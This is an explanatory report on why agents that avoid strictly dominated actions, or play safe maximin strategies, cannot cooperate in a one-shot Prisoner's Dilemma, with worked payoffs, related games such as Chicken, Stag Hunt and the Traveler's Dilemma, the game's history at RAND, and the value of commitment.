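# Why agents that avoid dominated actions cannot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what this costs safe agents

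## What are dominated actions, the Prisoner's Dilemma and safe play?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Game theorists therefore call cooperation a *strictly dominated* action, meaning that another available action earns the player more in every case. Avoiding such actions is about the weakest standard of rationality in game theory, yet two players who both meet it will defect and earn less than if they had both cooperated.

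A related idea is *safe* play, which means playing in a way that guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent. Safe play also leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in other games it can lead to different choices than avoiding dominated actions does.

### The game and its payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. A payoff measures how much the player values the outcome, and it need not represent money or self-interest. If a player cares about the other's welfare, the payoffs already include that concern, and a player who cares enough is playing a different game. The players choose independently, without collaborating or communicating, an assumption on which Nash (1951) based his theory in *Non-Cooperative Games*.

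Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma with example payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row, and the second to the player who picks the column.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard names for the four payoffs are the temptation T (4) for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R (3) for mutual cooperation, the punishment P (1) for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S (0) for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give a Prisoner's Dilemma.

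The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a story that produces these numbers. Bill and Rose each own a cap, his blue and hers red, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each gets 3. If both keep their caps, each gets 1. If only one gives a cap away, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 4. The story shows that the dilemma can arise in ordinary trade.

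Some authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S. The payoffs above satisfy this, since the average is 2 and R is 3. Two players who took turns defecting on each other would therefore each average 2 per round, less than they would earn from steady cooperation.

### Dominance

One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff against every possible choice by the others. Suppose a player can go Up or Down while the opponent goes Left or Right. Up gives the player 5 against Left and 2 against Right, while Down gives 4 and 1. Up strictly dominates Down because its payoff is one higher in either case. The comparison is between payoffs against the same opponent choice, so it doesn't matter that Down against Left (4) gives more than Up against Right (2).

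*Weak* dominance allows ties. One action weakly dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every case and higher in at least one. If Down's payoff against Right rises from 1 to 2, Up dominates Down only weakly, because it is better against Left and equal against Right. Similarly, defecting only weakly dominates cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the sucker's payoff rises to equal the punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this game a weak Prisoner's Dilemma and notes that defecting still seems the rational choice.

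A player can also randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions, such as "Up with probability 0.7, Down with probability 0.3", and its value is its expected payoff, the probability-weighted average. A mixed strategy can dominate an action that no single action dominates. Suppose a player has three actions and the opponent has two. The player's first action gives payoffs of 4 and 0 against the opponent's two actions, the second gives 0 and 4, and the third gives 1 and 1. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 2 against either of the opponent's actions, so the third is strictly dominated.

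A *dominance-avoiding agent* never plays an action that is strictly dominated by another action or by a mixture of actions. It may still play weakly dominated actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent defects, because defecting yields 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects.

Mixed strategies have a tidy form in the running game. Let Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives Row an expected payoff of

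4(1 − p)q + 3pq + 1(1 − p)(1 − q) + 0·p(1 − q) = 1 + 3q − p.

So Row gets 1 less by cooperating, whatever Column does, and 3 more if Column cooperates, whatever Row does. The same holds with the roles reversed. These amounts are fixed only because T + S equals R + P in this game, which is not true of every Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Equilibrium, and outcomes that are better for both

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff given what the other players are doing. A strictly dominated action is never a best response. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which every player is playing a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

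Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the running example. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects lowers their own payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to defection.

Strictly dominated actions never appear in a Nash equilibrium, but weakly dominated ones can. For example, in a game where both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, A weakly dominates B. Yet both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone.

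A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, since it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing their action alone, and this improvement requires both to change.

### The maximin value and safe strategies

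The *maximin value* of a game for a player is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee against any opponent. Each available strategy has a worst-case expected payoff, and the maximin value is the highest of these.

In the running game, defecting yields 4 or 1, so its worst case is 1. Cooperating yields 3 or 0, so its worst case is 0. If the player mixes the two, the worst opponent never cooperates, so q is 0 and the formula above gives the player 1 − p. This is highest when p is 0. The maximin value is therefore 1, and a player secures it only by always defecting.

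This way of choosing treats the opponent as someone who wants to do harm, even if they suffer for it. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, objects that it leads to exceedingly conservative play. The assumption is reasonable in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and maximin strategies coincide with Nash equilibrium strategies. In other games they can differ. Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. The maximin strategy is always to swerve, which guarantees at least −1. But the game has three Nash equilibria: one in which each driver swerves with probability 0.9, and two in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

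A strategy is *safe* if it guarantees at least the maximin value, and a *safe agent* plays only safe strategies. Every safe agent is also a dominance-avoiding agent. If a strategy gives some probability to a strictly dominated action, the player could move that probability to whatever dominates it and earn more against every opponent. This would raise the worst-case payoff, so the original strategy was not safe. However, a dominance-avoiding agent is not always safe. In Chicken, neither action is dominated, since going straight is better against a driver who swerves and swerving is better against one who goes straight. A dominance-avoiding agent may therefore go straight, which a safe agent may not do.

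McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced a looser version of safety. A program that models its opponent and plays a best response to that model can lose heavily when the model is wrong. They wanted to cap this loss while keeping the benefits of modelling. They called a strategy *epsilon-safe* if its expected payoff, whatever the others do, is never more than epsilon below the safe value. (They write "minimax value" for what this report calls the maximin value.) When epsilon is 0, the strategy is safe. In the running game, an agent that cooperates with probability 0.1 has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.9, so its strategy is 0.1-safe. The guarantee covers only the average payoff, and against a defector this agent still gets 0 about one time in ten.

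Sources differ on how widely these terms apply. Ganzfried says they are defined only for two-player zero-sum games. McCracken and Bowling ran their experiments on one such game, rock-paper-scissors, but they state the definition for games in general, and the inequality makes sense whether or not the players' interests are opposed. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024) likewise starts from two-by-two games and computes which strategies stay within a stated worst-case allowance. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses the terms more narrowly, for zero-sum games, and measures the allowance from the guarantee of a fixed starting strategy.

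Playing safe can mean giving up winnings, even in rock-paper-scissors, where it is the textbook solution. A player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, so it never loses on average but cannot profit from weak opponents. When McCracken and Bowling ran round-robin tournaments among 25 entries to a programming competition, the random player came 20th. The programs that finished above it took some risk to profit from weaker opponents.

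In this report, *exploitation* means leaving an agent with less than its maximin value, as when a defector leaves a cooperator with 0 instead of the 1 that the cooperator could have secured. In work on poker-like and other competitive games, the word usually refers to what the winner gains. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), for instance, describes methods for profiting from an opponent's mistakes without risking the value of the game. *Safe* refers only to the agent's own payoff, so a perfectly safe agent can still harm others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects on everyone, including a partner who cooperates and gets 0.

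### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. They doubted that real people would settle on the Nash equilibrium when it was plainly worse for both players than cooperating. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play one hundred rounds.

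Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the original payoffs, which were not symmetric. Mutual cooperation earned the row player half a cent and the column player one cent, while mutual defection earned the row player nothing and the column player half a cent. Over a hundred rounds, constant defection, the equilibrium, would have earned them $0 and $0.50, and constant cooperation $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65, so the row player got four fifths of the gain available from constant cooperation and the column player less than a third.

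Flood and Dresher read the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play Nash equilibria. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the usual theory. Nash disagreed. He argued that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each player can respond to what the other has done, so the experiment was not a fair test of a single play. It also had only one pair of subjects, so it could not have settled much.

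The prison story came a few months later. According to Roth, Albert Tucker, a mathematician and Nash's doctoral supervisor, saw the game on Dresher's blackboard. Tucker wanted a way to present it to psychologists at Stanford. In his version, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's unpublished notes, titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the name "prisoner's dilemma", often credited to Tucker, was not in his original handout and that its earliest known appearance in print is in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

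The equilibrium prediction troubled Flood and Dresher, but in a single play, dominance alone is enough to cause the problem. An agent needs to know only its own payoffs to avoid strictly dominated actions. It doesn't need to predict the other player's choice or know their payoffs. Whatever the other player chooses, following this rule never lowers the agent's payoff, so it seems like a minimal requirement for a sensible agent. Yet two agents who follow it in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 1 each, while two who ignored it could get 3 each by cooperating.

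## Why does avoiding dominated actions rule out cooperation?

Defecting gives Row a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. Those are Column's only two options, so cooperation is strictly dominated, and an agent that avoids dominated actions never cooperates.

Defecting is better for Row by 1 in both columns, so it is also better by 1 on average, however likely Row thinks Column is to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's, so they could be in different units.

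For general payoffs, Row gains T − R by defecting against a cooperator and P − S by defecting against a defector. The proof requires only that both gains are positive. It does not use R > P, the condition that makes mutual defection worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

In some social dilemmas, ruling out cooperation takes more than one step. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in such games, includes one called Trust, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Sharing is strictly dominated, but investing isn't, because the investor does better by investing if the other player shares. Investing becomes dominated only after the investor rules out sharing, which requires knowing the other player's payoffs and expecting the other player to act on them. Removing actions in rounds like this is called *iterated elimination*.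 A dominance-avoiding agent stops after the first round, so it may invest when playing Trust, but it can't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the first round removes cooperation for both players.

### Cooperating only some of the time

Always defecting strictly dominates every mixture that contains any cooperation, so an agent that avoids dominated actions can't keep a little cooperation by randomising. Row's expected payoff, worked out earlier, is 1 + 3q − p, where p and q are the probabilities that Row and Column cooperate. Cooperating with probability p therefore lowers Row's expected payoff by exactly p, whatever q is. For example, cooperating one time in a hundred lowers it by 0.01.

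With other Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the loss is p[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)]. It can vary with Column's behaviour, but it is positive whenever p is positive.

The same formula shows what both players lose by defecting. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p = 1 + 2p, so each gains 2 per unit when both raise p. But each agent controls only its own probability of cooperating, and it gains 1 per unit by lowering it.

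### Safe agents inherit the result

Safe agents never play strictly dominated actions, because moving probability from such an action to whatever dominates it would raise the worst-case payoff. In a finite game, the other players have finitely many combinations of choices, so there is a smallest amount η (eta) > 0 by which the dominating action or mixture beats the dominated one. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) uses the same fixed margin in its proofs.

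If a strategy plays the dominated action with probability w, switching that probability to the dominating action raises its expected payoff by at least wη against every combination of the other players' actions. Its worst case therefore also rises by at least wη, so the original strategy's worst case was at least wη below the maximin value. In the running game η is 1, so the shortfall equals the probability of cooperating.

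The proof requires a finite game. Suppose instead that an opponent can name any positive whole number n, and an agent chooses between an action whose payoff is always 0 and one whose payoff is 1/n. The second action strictly dominates the first. But the opponent can make 1/n as close to 0 as it likes, so neither action guarantees any particular payoff above 0, and the dominated action counts as safe.

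Avoiding dominated actions demands less of an agent than caution does, as the Chicken example showed, so the result about cooperation is stronger. An agent can't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it refuses any action that does worse than another in every case, even if it isn't cautious and doesn't expect the worst of anyone.

### Could a different equilibrium rescue cooperation?

In games with several equilibria, players stuck in a bad one can hope to move to a better one. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no better Nash equilibrium, because cooperation is strictly dominated and no Nash equilibrium can contain a strictly dominated action. Two other solution concepts are more permissive than Nash equilibrium, so we should check whether either allows cooperation.

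A *correlated equilibrium* adds a trusted device, like a traffic light. The device draws a combination of actions from a distribution known to all the players and privately shows each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the device when the others do too.

Such a device can help in Chicken. Suppose it flips a fair coin to choose which driver to tell to swerve, and tells the other to go straight. A driver told to swerve knows the other is going straight, so swerving gives −1 and going straight gives −10. A driver told to go straight knows the other is swerving, so going straight gives 1 and swerving gives 0. Each driver therefore does as told and expects 0 on average, compared with −0.1 in the equilibrium where both randomise independently.

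In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the device fails if it ever tells a player to cooperate. Suppose it tells Row to cooperate, and Row infers that Column will cooperate with probability r. Row's expected payoff is 3r from obeying and 1 + 3r from defecting, so Row disobeys. *Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021) proves more generally that every correlated equilibrium gives probability zero to any action that iterated elimination removes. If elimination leaves a single outcome, as it does here, that outcome is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

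*Rationalizability* drops the requirement that players' expectations be correct. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others, under which they choose only actions that they could justify in the same way, and so on without end. Bernheim proposed the idea in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) because he thought rationality alone gave players no reason to play a Nash equilibrium. David Pearce proposed it independently. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player gets 3 in the only equilibrium. If both players instead keep to two other rationalizable actions, and each is equally likely to outguess the other, they expect 3.5 each. So a looser concept can allow better outcomes in some games.

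It makes none in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because no belief at all makes cooperation a best response. The link between the two ideas also runs the other way. Pearce proved that in a finite game, an action that is never a best response is always strictly dominated, perhaps by a mixture. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) gives a short proof along these lines:

1. Suppose action a is never a best response. Then for every belief about the others, some reply earns more than a.
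2. Imagine a contest in which an adversary picks the belief, trying to make a look as good as possible, and the player then picks a reply. The player always comes out ahead of a.
3. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games allows the order to be reversed. The player can commit to one mixture before the adversary picks the belief, and still come out ahead.
4. That one mixture beats a under every belief, so it strictly dominates a.

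With several opponents, the agent must be allowed to believe that their choices are correlated. Otherwise, according to lecture slides from Columbia University, some actions are never best responses but are not strictly dominated.

By Pearce's theorem, an agent that avoids dominated actions plays only actions that would be best under some belief about what the others will do. Cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is not best under any belief, because defecting is better for the agent even if it is certain the other player will cooperate.

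*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) starts with axioms that any acceptable solution concept should satisfy, about rationality and about how the solutions of related games fit together. It shows that a concept satisfying these axioms never selects an outcome that is eliminated by repeatedly restricting players with a dominant action to that action. This result covers even concepts that nobody has proposed yet. It adds little for the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because in one version of the result the rationality axiom already rules out playing anything other than a dominant action. Someone who wants to defend cooperation would reject that axiom.

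### The same problem with four players

Economists study the many-player version as the *public goods game*. In a common form, four players each start with 20 units and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including those who gave nothing. *Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017) used this form with both laboratory and online participants.

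For each unit a player contributes, they get back 1.6/4 = 0.4 units, so they lose 0.6. The four players together get back 1.6 units, a net gain of 0.6. The table shows what one player earns by keeping everything and by contributing everything.

| Total contributed by the other three | Keep all 20 | Contribute all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 20 | 28 | 16 |
| 40 | 36 | 24 |
| 60 | 44 | 32 |

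Contributing everything leaves a player with 12 less than contributing nothing in every row, so contributing nothing is dominant. If all four players avoid dominated actions, they end with 20 each, but they would have ended with 32 each if all had contributed everything. Contributing nothing is also the only safe strategy, since it guarantees 20 and every unit contributed lowers the guarantee by 0.6.

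A contributor here can earn more than if everyone defected, even when someone else free rides, whereas a lone cooperator in the two-player game cannot. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* gives an example with one free rider and three full contributors. The free rider earns 44 and the contributors earn 24 each, more than the 20 they would each earn if everyone defected. But each contributor could have earned 36 by keeping their own units while the other two still contributed.

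In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) give the general condition for the dilemma as a < 1 < na, where n is the number of players and a is the return to each player from one contributed unit. Each contributed unit then returns less than one unit to the contributor but more than one unit to the group as a whole. With a multiplier of 1.6, a = 1.6/n, so the condition holds for any group of two or more. For two players, a is 0.8, and the choice between giving everything and giving nothing is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 36, R = 32, P = 20 and S = 16. In larger groups a is smaller, so a contributor loses more. With eight players, someone who gives all 20 units loses 16 on net.

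### What the proof assumes

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so anyone who wants to escape the conclusion has to find a situation where one of its assumptions fails.

- The payoffs already include everything the player cares about, such as guilt, reputation and the other player's welfare.
- The players meet once. If they will meet again, defecting today may change what the other does tomorrow, and the table leaves that out.
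- Neither player can make their action depend on the other's. Suppose Column could see Row's move and copy it. Row would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation would no longer be dominated for Row.
- The two choices are independent. Comparing payoffs within a column means holding Column's choice fixed while Row's varies, which is questionable if, say, both players are copies of one program.

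Whether defecting strictly dominates cooperating also depends on which other actions are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player can decline to play, giving both a payoff between P and R, say 2. Against a partner who declines, cooperating and defecting both yield 2, so defecting no longer strictly dominates cooperating, and an agent that avoids dominated actions may cooperate. A safe agent will decline to play, since that guarantees 2 and defecting guarantees only 1.

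Letting the players talk first makes no difference by itself. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models messages sent before a possible conflict. In that model, a player with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs always attacks, whatever either side has said, because messages don't change the payoffs. Akin observes in *The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a player who has agreed to cooperate hopes the other will keep the agreement, since defecting would then bring the temptation payoff. A binding agreement is different because it removes the option of defecting or penalizes it.

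### Wouldn't a kind player cooperate?

The payoffs are usually taken to include any kindness the players feel toward each other, so players who are kind enough are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is the reply to many people's first reaction, which is that a decent person would cooperate anyway. The running example shows how much kindness is enough to change the game.

Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars and Row values each dollar that goes to Column at half a dollar of their own, as in an exercise from Osborne's *Introduction to game theory*. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to Row, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 4. Cooperating with a defector is worth 2, and mutual defection 1.5. Cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever Column does, so a Row that avoids dominated actions must cooperate. The two actions are equally good for Row when Row values Column's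 dollar at a third of their own. Below that, Row can care about Column and still defect. At a quarter, defecting is better by 0.25 whatever Column does, and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Unselfish players can also face the dilemma. If two people each want to help a different charity, and neither cares about the other's, their payoffs may be exactly those in the original table.

This reply allows any act of cooperation to be explained away as a sign that the payoffs were different, which is a fair complaint if someone uses the theorem to predict how people behave. The theorem covers only agents whose full preferences have the Prisoner's Dilemma ordering, and it can't show how common that ordering is. For example, Osborne describes two friends working on a joint project, each tempted to let the other do the work, and adds that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model if each would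 rather work hard when the other does.

The kind of kindness a player has also matters. In Akin's example, a player would feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator, and so values that outcome less. Suppose guilt lowers its value from 4 to 2. Cooperating is now better against a cooperator, by 3 to 2, and defecting is still better against a defector, by 1 to 0. Neither action is dominated, so an agent that avoids dominated actions may cooperate. But the game is now a Stag Hunt, and cooperating is still unsafe. It guarantees only 0, while defecting guarantees at least 1, so a safe agent defects even though it would feel guilty if its partner cooperated.

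## In which games does this restriction cost something, and how much?

An agent loses nothing by refusing to play a strictly dominated action against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, because the dominating action would have given it a higher payoff. Any loss must come from how the other players behave, since they may follow the same rule or respond to knowing that the agent follows it. A safe agent can lose more, because safety also rules out actions that would have done well against the opponent it actually meets.

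In a two-player zero-sum game, neither restriction lowers the agent's payoff against an optimal opponent. Such an opponent can hold the agent to its maximin value, which a safe strategy guarantees. Safe strategies never use strictly dominated actions, so avoiding those actions rules out no safe strategy. The players also can't both gain by cooperating. A safe agent gives up potential payoff only against weaker opponents, which the random rock-paper-scissors player, for example, couldn't exploit.

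### Five games with the same four numbers

Rearranging the payoffs from the running example (4, 3, 1 and 0) produces games in which the two restrictions have quite different effects. Each game is symmetric, so the numbers below are one player's payoffs.

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperate with a defector (S) | Defect on a cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) | Strictly dominated action | Safe action | Two safe agents get |
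|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Cooperate | Defect | 1 each |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | None | Defect | 1 each |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | None | Cooperate | 3 each |
| Deadlock | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 3 each |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Defect | Cooperate | 4 each |

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) divides these games in the same way, with a dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Harmony but not in Stag Hunt or Chicken. A dominant action can lead to a good outcome. In Harmony it leads both players to their best outcome. In Deadlock both players defect and get 3 each, more than the 1 each they would get by cooperating.

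In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. If the other hunter cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 4q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Cooperating is therefore better when q is above one half, and a dominance-avoiding agent may cooperate whenever it believes q is that high. A safe agent may not, because cooperating guarantees only 0, while defecting guarantees 1. Two safe agents therefore get 1 each instead of the 4 each they would get by cooperating, a loss that dominance avoidance doesn't force on them.

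In Chicken, safety leads to cooperation instead. Swerving is the cooperative action, and with these payoffs it guarantees 1, while going straight guarantees only 0. Two safe agents therefore both swerve and get 3 each. This is better than the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability 1/2 and expects 2. Two agents that merely avoid dominated actions may both go straight and crash. The drawback of safety is that a driver who knows the other is safe can go straight and get 4, leaving the safe driver with 1. This isn't exploitation in the sense used here, because 1 is the safe driver's maximin value, but it is 2 less than the safe driver would get if both swerved.

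### One game in 78

To see how unusual the Prisoner's Dilemma is, we can list every two-by-two game by how each player ranks the outcomes, since these rankings determine whether one action dominates another. Without ties, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games. Many of these are the same game with different labels. According to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024), ignoring the labels of the rows and columns leaves 144 games, and also ignoring which player is which leaves 78. The last step doesn't halve the number because 12 of the 144 games look the same to both players, while the other 132 form 66 pairs.

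Rapoport and Guyer sorted these 78 games into ten categories in 1966. One category, "strongly stable with deficient equilibrium", contains only the Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) notes in a review and extension of their scheme. A short argument confirms that no other game on the list has two dominant actions leading to an outcome that is worse for both players than some alternative:

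1. Call each player's dominant action "defect". If only Row switches to cooperating, Row is worse off. If only Column switches, Column is worse off. So the only outcome that could be better for both is mutual cooperation.
2. For it to be better for both, each player must have R > P.
3. Because defecting is dominant, each player also has T > R and P > S.
4. Together these give T > R > P > S for both players, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

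Both players have a dominant action in 21 of the 78 games, exactly one player does in 36, and neither does in 21. In 20 of the 21 games where both do, no other outcome is better for both players than the one their dominant actions produce.

But a similar loss can occur when only one player has a dominant action. Suppose Row has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and Column has Stag Hunt payoffs. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

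| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Column would cooperate if Row did. But Row defects, and Column's best reply is to defect too, so they get 1 each instead of 3 and 4. Row's refusal to play a dominated action hurts both players, even though Column has no dominated action. Column's ranking can take three forms, depending on where it places defecting while Row cooperates, so three of the 36 games with one dominant action work this way.

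These counts cover the possible rankings and don't measure how often people or machines end up in each game, so a rare ranking could still describe a common situation. They also leave out ties. With ties allowed, there are 726 games, and *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* widens the category to include others that resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Eliminating actions round after round

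In larger games, how much the players lose can depend on how many rounds of elimination they carry out. The Traveler's Dilemma is an extreme case. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two travellers whose identical luggage an airline has damaged. Each claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, each traveller gets that amount. If they differ, the traveller with the lower claim gets that claim plus $2, and the other gets the lower claim minus $2.

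If both travellers plan to claim 100, either could claim 99 instead and get 101. But 99 dominates 100 only weakly, since 99 and 100 both bring 48 if the other traveller claims 50. No single claim strictly dominates 100, but a mixture does. One such mixture is to claim 99 about two times in three, 98 a third as often as 99, 97 a third as often as 98, and so on down to 2.

- Against a claim of 100, this mixture has an expected payoff of about 100.50, compared with 100.
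- Against a lower claim k, claiming 100 brings k − 2. Any claim in the mixture above k brings the same. A claim of exactly k brings 2 more, and claims one, two or three dollars below k bring 3, 2 or 1 more.
- Claims more than four dollars below k bring less than k − 2, but the mixture makes them too rare to outweigh the gains.

So a mixture of claims strictly dominates 100. Halpern and Pass write that no claim is strictly dominated, which is true only if we count domination by single claims and not by mixtures. Such mixtures are easy to miss, but Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* that a computer can check for one by solving a single linear program.

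The first round removes nothing else, because every claim from 2 to 99 is the best reply to a claim one dollar higher. A dominance-avoiding agent therefore gives up only the claim of 100. Two such agents can still claim 99 each, and each then loses $1 compared with the best they could do together.

Now suppose each traveller also knows that the other won't claim 100. The highest remaining claim is 99, and a similar mixture of lower claims strictly dominates it. Once 99 is removed, 98 is dominated in the same way, and so on. After 98 rounds only the claim of 2 is left, and each traveller gets $2. Each round requires the travellers to reason one level further about each other's reasoning, although some learning algorithms go through the same rounds without reasoning about anyone. A safe agent claims 2 immediately, without any beliefs about the other traveller, because claiming 2 guarantees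 $2 and any higher claim earns nothing against a traveller who claims 2.

Real players mostly make claims near the maximum. Halpern and Pass report an experiment by Becker, Carter and Naeve, who asked members of the Game Theory Society for entries and received 51. Of the 45 people who submitted a single claim, 33 chose 95 or more and only three chose 2. Against all the entries, a claim of 97 earned the most, averaging $85.09, and a claim of 2 earned the least, averaging $3.92.

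Halpern and Pass propose a different rule that fits these results better. A claim's *regret* against a given claim by the other traveller is how much less it earns than the best reply would have. Under their rule, a traveller chooses among the claims whose largest possible regret is smallest. These are the claims from 96 to 100, whose regret never exceeds $3. If both travellers keep to that range and apply the rule again, they choose 97, the only claim whose regret then never exceeds $2.

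One objection is that a traveller who expects the other to claim 97 should claim 96. Halpern and Pass accept this, but reply that their players are mostly unsure what the other will do. The players give only a small weight to the possibility that the other follows the same rule, and a much smaller weight to each further level of reasoning. Another point in the proposal's favour is that its answer depends on the size of the bonus and penalty. It selects 2 when these reach $50, whereas iterated elimination selects 2 whatever their size. In experiments by Capra and colleagues, people claimed high amounts when the penalty was small and drifted down to the minimum when it was large.

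The regret rule doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the best reply to either action, so its regret is always 0, while cooperating always has a regret of 1.

### Committing to a dominated action

An agent can also lose by being unable to promise that it will play a dominated action. Conitzer and Sandholm, in their work on computing the best strategy to commit to, use this example:

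| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row gets 1 more from Up than from Down whether Column plays Left or Right, so Down is strictly dominated. If the players choose at the same time, Column expects Up and plays Left, and Row gets 2. If Row can instead publicly commit to Down before Column chooses, Column prefers Right, which gives Column 1 rather than 0, and Row gets 3.

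Row does better still by committing to a mixture. If Row commits to tossing a fair coin between Up and Down, Column expects 0.5 from either reply. If Column then picks Right, Row expects 3.5, the average of 4 and 3. This relies on Column breaking the tie in Row's favour, a standard assumption that *Pure or Unstable* (2026) builds into its definition of the leader's optimal strategy. Without that assumption, Row can play Down with probability 0.51, which makes Column strictly prefer Right, and still expect 3.49.

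A player who can commit to mixtures never does worse than in its best Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its part of that equilibrium. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the leader's payoffs are also at least as high as those in correlated equilibrium. Committing to a single action carries no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces rock in advance loses to paper, but would break even on average in equilibrium.

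These gains require a commitment that Row can't take back, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) makes explicit. Once Column has chosen Right, Row would rather play Up and get 4. If Column knows that Row never plays a dominated action when it's time to act, Column won't believe the announcement, and Row gets 2. Avoiding dominated actions therefore lowers Row's payoff by 1 or 1.5 in this game, even though Down never gives Row more than Up against the same reply. Row avoids this loss by applying the rule to the larger game in which committing is itself a move. There, committing to Down changes Column's reply, so the commitment isn't dominated. It therefore matters whether a designer applies the rule to an agent's choice of policy or to each action it takes.

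Unconditional commitment doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Commitment helps only when it changes the other player's best reply, and Column's best reply is always to defect, so if Row commits to cooperating, it gets 0 instead of 1. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) includes the same condition in its general analysis, where a leader with a strictly dominated strategy can gain from commitment only if the follower has no strictly dominated strategy. To gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would need to make its own action depend on Column's, which is possible for programs that can read each other.

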